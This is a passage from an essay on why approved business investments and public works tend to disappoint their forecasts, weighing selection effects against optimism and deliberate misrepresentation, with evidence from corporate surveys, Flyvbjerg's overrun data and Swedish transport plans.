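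Rasmusen worked out when this advice is right. In the model, a boss runs a firm whose current way of doing business earns a known profit. A staffer measures the profit from a new policy, which could be an investment, a technology or a reorganisation, and the measurement has an unbiased error. The staffer doesn't know what new policies are usually worth, but the boss does. The boss treats the spread of their profitability as a prior and shrinks the staffer's figure towards the average. If both profits and errors follow bell curves, the lowest estimate that the boss should accept is:

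threshold = current profit + (variance of errors ÷ variance of new policies' profits) × (current profit − average new policy's profit)

The table gives some of Rasmusen's thresholds for a firm that now earns 100, when the profits of new policies have a standard deviation of 15.

| Average new policy | Errors of 5 | Errors of 10 | Errors of 15 | Errors of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 106 | 122 | 150 | 456 |
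| 90 | 101 | 104 | 110 | 171 |
| 98 | 100.2 | 101 | 102 | 114 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Suppose the average new policy earns 90 and the errors have a standard deviation of 15. The boss should reject a policy measured at 108, because such a policy would earn 99 on average. An outsider who sees only the measurement will think the boss is timid, and nobody will find out what the rejected policy would have earned.

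Rasmusen uses this result to explain a common complaint about American managers. In 1982, Hayes and Garvin criticised companies that demanded returns of 30% or more from new projects while earning less than 20% on their existing investments. A firm that expects results to fall short of forecasts should set its hurdle above the return it hopes to get. Dislike of risk could also explain a high hurdle, but Rasmusen calculates that a threshold of around 110 would require about four times the stock market's price of risk.

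The argument depends on three conditions. The average new policy must be worse than the current one, which Rasmusen considers normal because the firm chose its current policy from several candidates. The firm must also know what its current policy earns. If that figure is an equally noisy estimate, the firm has no reason to favour the current policy. Finally, the firm must be unable to try a new policy and quickly drop it, since cheap trials can justify more experimentation.

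The shapes of the distributions matter too. Rasmusen assumes that the distributions of profits and errors are symmetrical around their averages and either single-peaked or flat. Suppose instead that half of a firm's proposals are worth $10 million, half are worth nothing, and estimates are typically off by $2 million. A proposal estimated at $8 million is well above the average of $5 million, but it is almost certainly a $10 million project that the analyst underestimated, so the boss should raise the estimate rather than lower it. Approved projects as a group will still be overestimated on average.

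With flat distributions, the errors must also be spread at least as widely as the profits. If new policies are equally likely to earn anything from 93 to 103, and no error exceeds 2, a policy measured at 100 is equally likely to earn anything from 98 to 102. Its expected profit is 100, so it needs no correction. If errors can be as large as 10, the same measurement rules nothing out, and the boss should expect the average of 98. (Rasmusen prints 96.5, having mistakenly allowed profits as low as 90.)

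A boss can follow this rule without understanding why it works. Rasmusen imagines one who marks forecasts down, believing that staff get emotionally attached to their projects, and who learns from experience how much to take off. The correction could be right even if the staff had no such attachment. Managers' opinions about why forecasts are too high are therefore weak evidence about the cause.

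### Fifty years of forecasts and results

*Fifty years of Research on Accuracy of Capital Expenditure Project Estimates* (Linder, 2005) reviews studies published between 1954 and 2002. The abstract refers to 35 studies, but the review describes and lists 25. They come from six countries and range from accounts of a single company to an analysis of 500 companies.

Linder gives no overall tally, but 15 of the 25 summaries report or suggest overly optimistic forecasts. Of the other ten, three describe cautious forecasts, three describe mixed or balanced errors, three give no direction, and one examines only failed investments. Of the 15, eight concern profits, returns, savings or cash flow, one concerns only the initial outlay, three cover both costs and results, and three do not specify which figures were too optimistic.

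The table shows the results of some of these studies as a percentage of the forecasts.

| Projects | Results as a share of forecast |
|---|---|
| Profitability of 150 projects at a large US company | 99.1% |
| Profitability of 71 projects at a second US company | 76.7% |
| Profitability of about 60 projects at a third US company | 95.8% |
| Cash flow at four large US companies, 1972–1974 | About 90% |
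| Cost-cutting projects at another large US company | 110% |
| Expansions of production at the same company | 60% |
| New products at the same company | 10% |

The last three rows come from a 1970 study by Joseph Bower, who thought cost savings were easier to estimate than prices and sales. Selection fits part of this pattern, because noisier forecasts produce larger disappointments. But people may also be more hopeful about new products, and a sponsor can exaggerate the sales of a new product more easily than the savings from a new machine. Selection on unbiased forecasts also can't explain why the cost-cutting projects beat their forecasts by 10%, so either those forecasts were cautious or the projects were lucky.

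Van Vleck's 1976 survey of 241 large US companies found that errors from optimistic planning were nearly three times as common as errors from pessimistic planning. Selection can produce the same ratio without any bias. If true values and errors are equally spread and a company approves half of its proposals, unbiased forecasts will be too high for 75% of the approved projects and too low for 25%.

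Van Vleck also found no clear relationship between forecasting accuracy and profitability. In Rasmusen's model, more successful firms set higher hurdles, so their approved projects should disappoint more if their forecasts are as noisy as other firms'. But Van Vleck used profits from a single year, 1972, which Linder considers a poor basis for judging long-term investments.

Two of the studies that Linder reviews inferred optimism by comparing companies' hurdle rates with their actual returns. Henderson calculated in 1971 that the 500 largest US industrial companies earned about 8% on their capital, although most had hurdle rates of about 15%, and he suspected a "massive failure" of their investment plans. Van Vleck made a similar comparison. Rasmusen's argument undermines this inference, because managers who expected returns to fall short of their analysts' forecasts would have set high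 hurdle rates on purpose.

Some studies don't fit either explanation well. Carter and Williams surveyed 246 British companies in the 1950s and found that earnings differed from forecasts by more than 50% in almost three quarters of them. If companies had chosen projects by such noisy forecasts, selection should have left earnings well below forecast. But overestimates and underestimates of earnings were almost equally common. Perhaps the forecasters were cautious enough to offset the selection effect, or the forecasts had little influence on which projects went ahead. The study also covered only part of each investment's life, so the final results may have been different.

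In a 1966 study of 38 Finnish companies, 75% said that their investments typically did better than forecast. A follow-up in 1975 found that about 85% of 46 companies often spent more than planned on the initial investment, while about 70% underestimated the benefits. Selection on unbiased forecasts cannot make projects do better than expected on average. If the companies reported their results accurately, either their forecasters must have been too cautious about benefits or the economy must have done better than they expected.

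Rasmusen cites another balanced record, from Beardsley and Mansfield's study of 57 new products and processes that a multibillion-dollar company developed between 1960 and 1965. Six forecasts were within 10% of the result, 26 were too optimistic and 25 were too pessimistic. Forecasts tended to be too low for large projects and too high for small ones. Rasmusen suggests that the strong growth of the 1960s may have made sensible forecasts look pessimistic. Alternatively, the researchers may have classed some projects as large because they had succeeded, a sorting problem that also affects studies of project size and cost overruns.

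Whether a company's forecasts look optimistic can depend on whom a researcher asks. Bromiley found in 1986 that some companies kept an optimistic forecast to motivate junior managers, an accurate one for top management and a conservative one for lenders. Many interviewees said that their forecasts of investment spending were 5% to 10% too high.

Linder concludes that many of the errors came from one-sided planning rather than chance. But selection can make random errors look one-sided. None of the comparisons in the review includes the true value of rejected projects, and none of the companies chose projects by lottery. The studies show that disappointment is common but not universal, and they cannot show how much of the overestimation was in the forecasts before managers chose among them.

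### First-of-a-kind plants

Studies of new industrial plants provide a better test because they compare estimates made at several stages. *Sample selection and cost underestimation bias in pioneer projects* (Quirk and Terasawa, 1986) considers privately financed plants that use new technology. These plants often go over budget even though they are not built under the defence contracts that economists had blamed for overruns on weapons. In the paper's model, companies reject or abandon plants that look expensive. Under certain conditions, this selection produces overruns even when the estimates are unbiased, with larger overruns for riskier projects.

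A 1981 study by Merrow, Phillips and Myers, which Linder also reviews, compared estimated and final costs for 44 pioneer plants. On average, estimates made early in engineering were 78% of the final cost, later engineering estimates were 83%, and estimates made at the start of construction were 93%. The errors were largest for plants that differed most from earlier ones. More than half of the plants also missed their production goals in their second six months of operation.

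If selection on the first estimate were the only cause, a later estimate with independent errors would be right on average. The later estimates were more accurate but still too low. Selection could explain the remaining gap if the estimates shared mistakes, or if companies kept abandoning plants whose latest estimates looked bad. Optimistic engineers or designs that grew during construction could also explain it.

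### Forecasts written to obtain money

*Forecasting Errors in Capital Budgeting* (Soares, Coutinho and Martins, 2007) compares the forecasts many companies made when applying to a Portuguese government agency for investment incentives with their performance after the investments. Sales fell significantly short of forecast, which also reduced expected profitability. Forecasts of operating costs were quite accurate, while errors in investment spending varied widely. The pattern of errors was unrelated to a company's size, industry or region, or to the incentives.

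Selection could explain part of this pattern. When a decision-maker chooses projects by forecast profit, each part of the forecast contributes to the chosen projects' average error in proportion to the variance of its own errors, if those errors are independent. If sales were much harder to predict than costs, we would therefore expect inflated sales forecasts and accurate cost forecasts. But investment spending is also volatile, so selection on profit should also favour projects whose applicants had underestimated it.

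Another obvious explanation is that the companies deliberately exaggerated these forecasts, which they wrote to obtain public support. The lack of a relationship with the incentives is only weak evidence against this, since every company in the database had applied for them. An auditor could learn more by asking the same companies for their private forecasts, or by following unsuccessful applicants that invested anyway. The second comparison would still leave out companies that gave up their plans.

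The World Bank's records raise a similar problem. Rasmusen describes an internal report that compared the expected returns on the Bank's projects with estimates made afterwards. The average expected return rose from 17% in 1968 to 29% in 1980, but the estimates made afterwards stayed between 13% and 17%. Expected returns may have risen because the Bank's leadership wanted to lend more. If this had only lowered the hurdle for approval, selection would have become weaker and the gap between expected returns and later estimates should have narrowed. The gap grew instead, which suggests that exaggeration or optimism increased, unless the forecasts also became much noisier.

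The economists Little and Mirrlees, who reported these figures, suggested another cause. Once a project looked certain to exceed the Bank's hurdle, staff had less reason to look for mistakes that made it seem too good, so they checked it less carefully than a borderline project. This would leave large overestimates in the records without changing many decisions.

### What finance officers think

In 1986, Pruitt and Gitman sent questionnaires to the 500 largest US industrial companies and received 121 replies. According to Rasmusen, 80% of the respondents thought that revenue forecasts for proposed investments were too high. Linder adds that 43% thought initial spending was generally underestimated. Intentional overstatement was blamed for the high revenue forecasts by 37%, and inexperience by 36%.

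Finance officers mostly see the results of approved projects, so they could easily blame forecasters for disappointment that selection caused. Rasmusen interprets "inexperience" to mean that junior staff do not know what projects are usually worth, so their estimates could be unbiased and still need correcting.

The 37% who saw deliberate exaggeration may well have been right, since they knew their colleagues. But sponsors can also exaggerate because they expect their forecasts to be adjusted. In the same survey, 59% agreed that decision-makers generally consider forecasts optimistic and adjust them, while 20% disagreed. If a board cuts every forecast by a fifth, a sponsor who submits an honest figure will be at a disadvantage. Sponsors may then add enough to cancel the cut, which would justify the board's suspicion even if it was wrong at first.

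Statman and Tyebjee's 1985 experiment on how people discount other people's forecasts also concerns this correction. Such an experiment can show what decision-makers believe about forecasters, but not whether company forecasts are biased upward before anyone selects among them.

### Forecasts that no board selected

Executives also make forecasts that have nothing to do with approving a project. If executives are generally too optimistic about their companies, these forecasts should be too high as well.

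*The Micro and Macro of Managerial Beliefs* (Barrero, 2019) uses a monthly survey of managers run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta with researchers at Chicago and Stanford. Most of the managers were finance chiefs, chief executives or owners. Each gave five possible figures for their company's sales growth over the next year, with a probability for each figure. Their answers were confidential, so they had little reason to exaggerate.

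The managers' forecasts were slightly below the actual results on average, by a barely statistically significant amount, so the managers were not too optimistic overall. But they were far too sure of their forecasts. Their probabilities implied that the forecasts would be off by about 4 percentage points on average, but they were off by about 18. The published version, *The micro and macro of managerial beliefs* (Barrero, 2022), reaches the same conclusions about optimism and overprecision. It also cites studies of German manufacturers and US finance chiefs that found little or no excess optimism about sales.

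Barrero's managers had good reason to hope for high sales but did not overestimate them, which is some of the best evidence against a general optimism bias among managers. Buehler's observers, by contrast, had no stake in when other students finished the tutorial. However, a manager can forecast the whole company's sales correctly and still be too optimistic about a new factory. Most of an established company's sales next year will come from existing products and customers, whereas a new factory has no sales record that managers can use to correct the plan. The data could also understate optimism if they leave out companies that closed during the year.

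Even without optimism, overprecision can cause disappointment because people shrink their estimates too little. Suppose a board is as overprecise about its project forecasts as Barrero's managers were about sales, and so believes its errors are only 4/18 of their actual size. In the equal-variance example, the approved tenth of projects have an average estimate of 2.48 and an average value of 1.24. This board would lower the average estimate only to 2.36 and still be disappointed by 1.12, nearly as much as if it had made no correction. The comparison is rough, since some of the 18-point error came from events that no one could have foreseen.

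Finance chiefs are also too sure of their stock market forecasts. In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2010) analysed more than 13,300 forecasts from 40 quarterly surveys between 2001 and 2011. Each executive gave a range that was meant to have an 80% chance of containing the next year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The ranges contained the actual return only 36% of the time. They were 14.5 percentage points wide on average, while the middle 80% of historical returns spanned 42.2 points.

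Project approval cannot explain these narrow ranges, because a company's board does not choose the stock market's return. In one survey, the executives also gave ranges for the returns on their own companies' investments. Those ranges implied a typical variation of 5.3%, compared with 36.5% for accounting returns on capital at US public companies. The benchmark is imperfect because the researchers could not observe the investments' true returns, but executives who were more overprecise about the market were also more overprecise about their own projects. Their companies tended to invest more, though Ben-David and colleagues do not claim to have shown that overprecision caused this.

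The study measures each executive's optimism relative to the others who answered at the same time, so it does not show whether the executives were too optimistic on average. The response rate was only 5% to 8%, although the researchers found no evidence that optimistic or overprecise executives were more likely to reply.

Companies' published spending plans may also show overprecision. Davidson, Du Pon and Ramasubramanian, in *Don't Get to the Point. Overprecision in Management Capital Expenditure Forecasts*, studied forecasts of capital spending from 2003 to 2021. Among companies that gave a range, those with narrower ranges were more accurate. Companies that gave a single figure were less accurate, which the researchers attribute to overprecision. A single figure may instead reflect simpler planning methods. Spending more than planned can be good or bad news, so we can learn little about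 optimism from these forecasts.

### How much of the error is noise?

Innovation Growth Lab's *Business Growth* describes a study of smaller businesses that separates bias from noise. In the study, 7,463 US entrepreneurs predicted their sales for the next three months and had a financial incentive to be accurate. Only 13% came within 10% of the actual figure. Bias accounted for 7.3% of the average squared error, and noise for the other 92.7%.

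If bias here means the average error across all the entrepreneurs, it was about 0.28 standard deviations of the noise, either upward or downward. In the equal-variance example, selection produces an average error twice that size, even when half of all projects go ahead. Errors with this mixture of bias and noise could therefore cause more disappointment through mild selection than through bias. But the entrepreneurs had already chosen to start or run a business, so the figures do not describe everyone who considered it.

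Some of the error that remains after removing the average error is predictable. *Quantifying Qualitative Survey Data* compares companies' sales forecasts with their balance sheets and finds that only the major errors are predictable. When the same companies repeatedly make large errors, a decision-maker may be able to correct their forecasts without lowering everyone else's.

Published earnings forecasts give a different impression from confidential surveys. A study described by the University of Iowa (2016) found that overconfident chief executives are more likely to issue earnings forecasts voluntarily, and that these tend to be too optimistic. But executives choose whether to publish, and if those who expect good results publish more often, the published forecasts can be too high on average even when executives as a group are unbiased. *Managerial optimism and corporate investment* (Lin,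 Hu and Chen, 2005) used earnings forecasts to identify optimistic managers in Taiwan. Among companies that had more difficulty raising money, investment depended more on available cash when the managers were optimists. This links optimism to investment decisions, but it does not measure managers' optimism before they decide to invest or publish.

Barrero also found that managers expected current conditions to last longer than they did, an error that selection could turn into optimism. For each extra percentage point of current sales growth, they overestimated the following year's growth by an additional 0.2 points. If one company is growing by 20% and another is shrinking by 10%, the first manager's forecast will, on average, err upward by 6 points more than the second's. If growing companies build factories and shrinking ones don't, the forecasts behind new factories will be too high even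 though managers' errors average zero across all companies. An auditor who asked the manager of a growing company for a fresh forecast during the same boom would probably get another overestimate, and could mistake it for a permanent optimism bias.

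## Do cost overruns on large public projects prove bias?

Railways, dams and other large public works usually cost more than their planners estimated. Bent Flyvbjerg, an economic geographer, has argued since 2002 that honest mistakes cannot explain this and that the estimates must be biased. But the records contain only projects that somebody decided to build, so selection could also have produced the overruns.

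### How large the overruns are

*The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) uses data on 2,062 public investments in 104 countries, dating from 1927 to 2013. It compares each project's final construction cost, adjusted for inflation, with the estimate at the time of the decision to build. Roads cost 24% more than estimated on average, railways 40% and dams 85%. None of the eight types of project cost less than estimated on average.

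Benefits varied more. Railways attracted 34% fewer passengers than forecast, and rapid bus systems fell 58% short. Roads, bridges, buildings and power plants delivered roughly the benefits their planners had promised. A few did so well that the overrun hardly mattered. A light-rail line between Karlsruhe and Bretten in Germany cost 78% more than estimated, but its benefits were 158% above forecast. In 80% of cases, however, extra benefits did not make up for extra costs.

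Other researchers have found smaller overruns. Eliasson and Fosgerau cite a review of 21 studies whose averages range from 0% to 50%. The size of an overrun depends heavily on which estimate it is measured from. Two of Flyvbjerg's critics, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, prefer the budget when the contract is signed, which usually gives a smaller overrun than the earlier budget, set when the decision to build is made. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, answer that decision-makers relied on the earlier budget. They add that Love's own study of 58 Australian transport projects found overruns in 95% of them, even when measured from the contract. Both sides therefore find that overruns are common, but they disagree about their size and cause.

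### Flyvbjerg's argument

The argument began with Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, who studied 258 transport projects worth $90 billion. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of them, and the average overrun was 28%. From this they reasoned as follows:

1. If the errors were honest technical mistakes, planners would overestimate costs about as often as they underestimate them, and by about as much.
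2. In fact, they underestimate costs far more often and by larger amounts, and the difference is much too big to be chance.
3. Technical mistakes should also shrink as methods improve, but overruns had not become smaller in 70 years.
4. Sincere optimism should fade as well, because a whole profession would notice after decades that its estimates were always too low.
5. Sponsors and builders profit when a low estimate gets a project approved, and they seldom suffer when the true cost emerges.
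6. The best explanation is therefore that they understate costs on purpose.

The researchers called this lying, though they also wrote that they had not given final proof of it.

### From lying to a mixture of causes

In 2003, *Harvard Business Review* asked Flyvbjerg to comment on an article by Lovallo and Kahneman, who blamed optimism for the same overruns. Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, recalls that the editor wanted to know which theory was right. Flyvbjerg objected that Lovallo and Kahneman had underrated the deliberate "cooking" of forecasts. They replied that he was wrong to assume that experts learn from their own and others' mistakes. If experts don't learn, optimism could still explain why forecasts haven't improved.

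Flyvbjerg and Kahneman continued the discussion in private, and Kahneman interviewed officials who planned infrastructure around New York. The two agreed that optimism and misrepresentation both cause overruns, and that their relative strength depends on political pressure. Optimism should dominate when little is at stake, as in most laboratory experiments. When a minister or chief executive must have a particular project, misrepresentation should dominate, with optimism adding to it.

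Flyvbjerg's later publications vary in how much weight they give to optimism and to deception. *Survival of the Un-fittest* (Flyvbjerg, 2009) still rejected optimism as the primary cause, while an article with Garbuio and Lovallo in the same year called delusion and deception complementary. A 2018 publication gave the root cause as "human bias, psychological and political". In 2021, Flyvbjerg and Bester described telling the head of a rail company that the root cause of an overrun was optimism, unless the company had deliberately misrepresented the figures. Flyvbjerg's other paper of that year puts strategic misrepresentation first among ten biases and says it is likely to dominate in the largest projects.

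In 2002, the lack of improvement in forecasts was given as a reason to reject optimism. But in 2021, Flyvbjerg and Bester found that the error had stayed constant for 86 years and took this as a sign that forecasters are "predictably irrational". A constant overrun fits both lying and optimism, so it cannot help us choose between them. It also fits selection, since unbiased forecasters have no bias to correct.

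### Evidence of deliberate understatement

The best evidence that sponsors lie comes from people who took part. Martin Wachs, a planning scholar, interviewed officials, planners and consultants who had worked on American public transport. One planner admitted repeatedly lowering the cost figures and raising the passenger figures for a local politician who wanted a federal grant. When the project disappointed, the politician told the press that the staff seemed to have made a big mistake. Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi heard similar accounts in Britain, including from a planner who said that planners often know the budget is too low but find it difficult to say so, because high costs reduce the chance of national funding. Flyvbjerg also quotes a consultant who asked an engineer why cost estimates were always too low. The engineer answered, "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing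 would be built".

The Sydney Opera House is the most famous case. Flyvbjerg and colleagues report that its first budget was 7 million Australian dollars and its final cost was 102 million. Joe Cahill, the premier of New South Wales, wanted construction far enough along that no successor could stop it. According to the architect's son, Kim Utzon, the published budget was an eighth of the real one. By that account, the real overrun was about 100%, and politics accounted for the rest of the well-known 1,400%.

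Differences between railways and roads also suggest deception. Rail projects typically compete for grants from a limited national budget, whereas road agencies usually receive a fixed sum to divide among their projects. Rail sponsors therefore have more to gain from a false forecast. In a study of 234 projects, respondents named deliberately slanted forecasts as a main cause of inaccurate traffic figures for 25% of the rail projects and none of the road projects. Fiercer competition would also strengthen selection, so railways could have larger overruns even if every sponsor were honest. But selection would not lead people to report that they or their colleagues had slanted the forecasts.

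It is harder to say how much of the average error comes from lying. Wachs acknowledged that most of the evidence was circumstantial, and it came from a small number of projects. The 25% figure is too low to explain the rail forecasts by itself. In Flyvbjerg's data, rail traffic was 51% below forecast on average. If a quarter of the forecasts were slanted and the rest were right on average, the average shortfall could not exceed 25%, even if the trains on the slanted projects ran empty. Either many more people slanted forecasts than admitted it, or something else also contributed to the shortfall.

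### The selection reply

The first step of Flyvbjerg's argument may be true of all the projects planners consider, but it is not true of the ones governments build. Quirk and Terasawa had already made this point in 1986 with a model in which companies drop first-of-a-kind plants that look expensive. *The Winner's Curse and Cost Estimation Bias in Pioneer Projects* (1984), an earlier version of their paper, adds that estimates built up from a project's parts tend to be too low even before selection. Selection may therefore increase an existing error.

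Eliasson and Fosgerau raised the same objection against Flyvbjerg and tested whether selection could produce overruns as large as the real ones. They started with 461 road and rail projects that had competed for a place in Sweden's transport plan for 2010–2021, and treated each project's appraised cost and benefit as the true values. They then generated forecasts by adding random errors that were unbiased across the whole list, and picked the 100 projects with the highest ratio of forecast benefit to forecast cost.

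They repeated this with different amounts of noise. A noise level of 0.3 means the errors have a standard deviation of about 30%. To see the effect of stiffer competition, they also copied the list ten times over and chose a tenth of the enlarged list.

| Noise | Share chosen | Actual cost above estimate | Forecast benefit above actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 22% | About 15% | About 15% |
| 0.5 | 22% | About 30% | About 30% |
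| 0.4 | 10% | Almost 40% | Almost 30% |

The cost figure in the last row nearly matches the average rail overrun in Flyvbjerg and Bester's data, although nobody in the simulation is optimistic or dishonest. The simulated benefit forecast is almost 30% above the actual benefit, so the project delivers about 23% less than promised, a smaller shortfall than the 34% for real railways.

Eliasson and Fosgerau say there is substantial evidence that sponsors lie. They claim to have refuted Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion.

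### How realistic is the simulation?

The simulated overruns depend on how noisy the estimates are, and Eliasson and Fosgerau had to assume a noise level. We can roughly estimate the real level from how widely overruns varied in the 2002 data. The last column of the table shows the simulated overruns at that level when the simulation chooses 100 of the 461 projects. The rail figure is an interpolation.

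| Type of project | Average overrun | Standard deviation of overruns | Simulated overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 20% | 30% | About 15% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34% | 62% | More than 30% |
| Railways | 45% | 38% | About 20% |

On these figures, selection could account for most of the overrun on roads, bridges and tunnels, but less than half of the overrun on railways, unless rail projects faced much stronger competition. The comparison probably overstates the effect of selection, because some of the variation in overruns comes from bad luck after approval, which could not have affected which projects were chosen. But selection also reduces the variation among approved projects, so the original estimates may have been noisier than the overruns suggest.

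Treating the Swedish appraisals as true values probably makes the simulated overruns too small. Real appraisals contain errors, which make projects look more different than they are. If the true values are closer together, errors have more influence on which projects are chosen. But the simulation cannot show whether the Swedish planners were optimistic, because it assumes they weren't.

A more serious objection is that governments may not choose by benefit-cost ratio. Eliasson and Fosgerau cite older studies of road planning in Sweden and Norway that found little or no sign that the ratio affected decisions. Other studies, including one of the same Swedish plan, found that benefits and costs mattered. Eliasson and Fosgerau reply that cost almost always matters because money is scarce, and that many ideas fail before anyone publishes an estimate.

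Estimates can be wrong by a large amount on average among approved projects even when they have only a weak influence on which projects are approved. In the equal-variance example, approving the top tenth of projects by estimate gives an average error of 1.24. If politics and other considerations make up three quarters of the variance in the scores that decide which projects win, the average error is still 0.62, half as large.

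The objection also weakens the claim that sponsors lie. If estimates did not influence approval, sponsors would have little reason to falsify them, except perhaps to defend a decision in public. Flyvbjerg himself writes that the projects that get built are those that "look best on paper", which describes selection. Of these explanations, only sincere optimism works just as well if decision-makers ignore the estimates.

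Road traffic does not fit the simulation. Half of the road forecasts in Flyvbjerg's data were wrong by more than 20%, roughly what noise of 0.3 would produce. With that much noise, the simulated planners overestimate the benefits of the chosen projects by about 15%, but traffic on the real roads averaged 9.5% above forecast. Either the traffic forecasts had little influence on which roads went ahead, or the forecasters were cautious enough to cancel out the effect of selection. Flyvbjerg interprets the balanced errors as ordinary technical mistakes, which is plausible only if governments did not use the forecasts to choose which roads to build. Selection by cost could still have caused the cost overruns.

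Selection may explain less of Flyvbjerg's figures than the simulation suggests, because those figures measure overruns from the budget at the formal decision. Flyvbjerg's team says that governments often make the real decision long before the formal one, and that overruns are typically much larger when measured from the earlier budget. If so, selection would act mainly on the early estimate and have less effect on an honest fresh estimate made for the formal decision.

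### The most extreme overruns

Cost overruns are unequal in size, which their average does not show. Kurtosis, a measure of the weight of extreme values, is 3 for a bell curve and 724 for the overruns in Flyvbjerg and Bester's data. A few enormous overruns could produce such a figure.

Selection can make extreme overruns more common among completed projects, but only up to a limit. If governments build a tenth of the candidates, any kind of error can be at most ten times as common among the projects they build as among all the candidates. If one in a hundred of those completed projects costs more than five times its estimate, then at least one in a thousand of all the candidates would overrun that much if built. Selection therefore cannot explain extreme overruns unless some candidates had very bad estimates or were exposed to disasters after approval.

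Selection alone could explain the average overrun on dams, though only if estimating errors were large. Suppose that governments choose the 10% of proposed dams that look cheapest for what they offer, and that the dams' true costs vary as much as the estimating errors do. If both follow a bell curve on a percentage scale, selection would produce an average overrun of 85% if roughly a third of all estimates were wrong by a factor of more than 1.7. Errors that large are not absurd for a structure whose cost depends on the rock beneath it. Even so, the kurtosis of the overruns would be below 20, so something else must explain the most extreme cases.

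An overrun can come from deliberate understatement, as in Sydney, or from an estimate that leaves out everything that might go wrong, which the World Bank calls the "EGAP principle" ("everything goes according to plan"). In 1987, Eurotunnel, the private owner of the Channel Tunnel, told investors that 10% would be a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. The overrun was 80%. Such an estimate may reflect optimism if its author believes it is the expected cost, or deception if the author only wants investors to believe so. It can also be an honest best-case or most likely figure that readers mistake for an average. One cannot tell from the size of the overrun which of these happened.

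### What the average overrun rules out

Flyvbjerg and Bester acknowledge that selection may affect their data. They write that if only projects that look good on paper go ahead, the records will show underestimated costs and overestimated benefits even if the estimates were "honest and balanced". They call the problem difficult and sometimes impossible to solve statistically.

Flyvbjerg and Bester still conclude that the main problem is bias, not error. They argue that random errors tend to cancel out, but this is not true of projects chosen for their low estimates. They say in a footnote that they use "bias" in the behavioural sense, but their tests show only that the errors lean one way, not that human behaviour is the reason.

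Bad luck is not a plausible explanation for average overruns that persisted for 86 years in so many countries. The data also count against the economist Albert Hirschman's suggestion that planners underestimate benefits as well as costs, so that the two mistakes offset each other. Anyone who pays for a railway should expect it to cost more than its budget, whether the planners were optimistic, they were dishonest, or the project was chosen because its estimate happened to be too low.

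The overruns also show that two popular beliefs cannot both be true: that planners' estimates are right on average across all the projects they consider, and that politicians ignore those estimates when they decide what to build. If both were true, the errors on completed projects would average about zero. So either the estimates influence which projects go ahead, or they were too low on average before the politicians chose, or both.

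## What happens when estimates are tracked, checked or corrected?

Most records of cost overruns compare one estimate with the final cost, so they cannot show when the estimate went wrong. Sweden's records are more useful because its Transport Administration re-estimates the cost of each large project whenever the government revises the national transport plan.

The plan covers twelve years, and the government revises it every four. A project normally enters the plan before anyone has settled its design or tested the soil. The government then has several chances to cancel it before construction starts, but it rarely does. A new plan usually drops only a few of the old plan's projects, and often none.

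Eliasson followed 292 investment projects through the plans that began in 2010, 2014, 2018 and 2022. Between a project's first listing and the point where it was ready to start, its estimated cost rose by almost 60% on average, even after adjusting for rising construction prices. But the most common change was close to zero, and the estimates rose by 20% or less for half of the projects and by less than 50% for three quarters. For the average to reach almost 60%, the estimates for the remaining quarter must have more than doubled on average.

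Eliasson also compared the final costs of 276 projects that Sweden finished between 2004 and 2022 with two late estimates.

| Estimate | Average overrun | Median overrun | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last national plan before the go-ahead | 11% | 4% | 36% |
| Government's go-ahead decision | 4% | 1% | 22% |

Roads and railways both overran by 4% on average, measured from the go-ahead decision. Flyvbjerg's averages are several times larger, even though they also start from the formal decision to build.

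### A few very large increases

The government cancels so few projects that the go-ahead estimate is in effect a fresh estimate of projects already chosen. If the early estimates were noisy but unbiased, and the government chose projects that looked cheap, we would expect the chosen projects' early estimates to be too low and their later ones to be about right, which fits the Swedish figures.

The shape of the distribution fits selection less well. When planners select on errors that follow a bell curve, both the average error and the most common error rise. In the equal-variance example with half of the projects approved, the average error is 0.56 and the most common is about 0.51. The most common change in Sweden was near zero, so this kind of selection cannot explain much of the 60%.

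Eliasson suggests that the early estimates give the most likely cost, which can be well below the average, as in Jørgensen's software example. Suppose four roads in five cost 100 million kronor, while the fifth runs into bad ground and costs 400 million. Planners who estimate 100 million for every road will be right four times out of five, but the average road will cost 60% more than that.

But selection can produce the same figures if the errors are rare and large. Suppose planners consider 100 roads, of which 70 would cost 100 million kronor each and 30, on bad ground, would cost 400 million each. Early surveys miss the bad ground under 14 roads and wrongly report it under 14 others. These errors cancel out, so the estimates are unbiased. The planners drop every road that seems to have bad ground and list the other 70. Of these, 56 cost what the planners expected and 14 cost four times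 as much, so the average overrun is again 60% and the most common overrun is zero. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to build the rejected roads and see whether 14 of them cost 100 million kronor instead of the estimated 400 million.

Projects also change on purpose during design, and Eliasson argues that the government's early commitment makes them grow. Managers care more about finishing the project than about saving money, and they treat the first estimate as a budget they can use up. Landowners and local councils can demand extras in return for their cooperation. The planning documents usually list additions to a project but rarely their cost, so nobody can work out how much of the 60% came from larger projects and how much from poor estimates of the original ones.

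*Rethinking the Study of Cost Overruns*, by Andalib and Mills, describes research by Andersen, Samset and Welde on 12 Norwegian projects whose costs rose by an average of about 350% during early planning and about 45% during implementation. One began as an upgrade to an old ski jump and ended as two new hills and a large arena. The researchers picked these projects because their overruns were exceptional, so the figures don't show how much costs rise on a typical project. Not all of the increase came from larger designs. The first estimate for the Oslo Opera House left out changes to the surrounding roads, which eventually cost more than the opera house.

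Optimism could also have made the early estimates too low. The Transport Administration's own staff seem to have little reason to lie, since its funding does not depend on the estimates for individual projects. But the government sometimes orders the Administration to list a project before anyone has assessed it in detail, which gives outside promoters a chance to understate its cost. If the staff were optimistic about every project at every stage, the go-ahead estimates would be too low as well, but the average overrun was only 4%. The staff may still be optimistic early on, when they have few facts to check their estimates against. Someone who imagines each road going to plan would estimate 100 million kronor, as would someone who knowingly reports the most likely cost.

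### Development banks check their forecasts

International development banks also forecast a project's economic rate of return before lending, then calculate it again about a year after the project is finished. This rate is the yearly return to society on the money invested. Parra López (2026), in *Optimism Bias in Multilateral Development Banks’ Infrastructure Appraisals*, compared the two figures for 574 transport projects. The table gives the averages.

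| Projects | Forecast return | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
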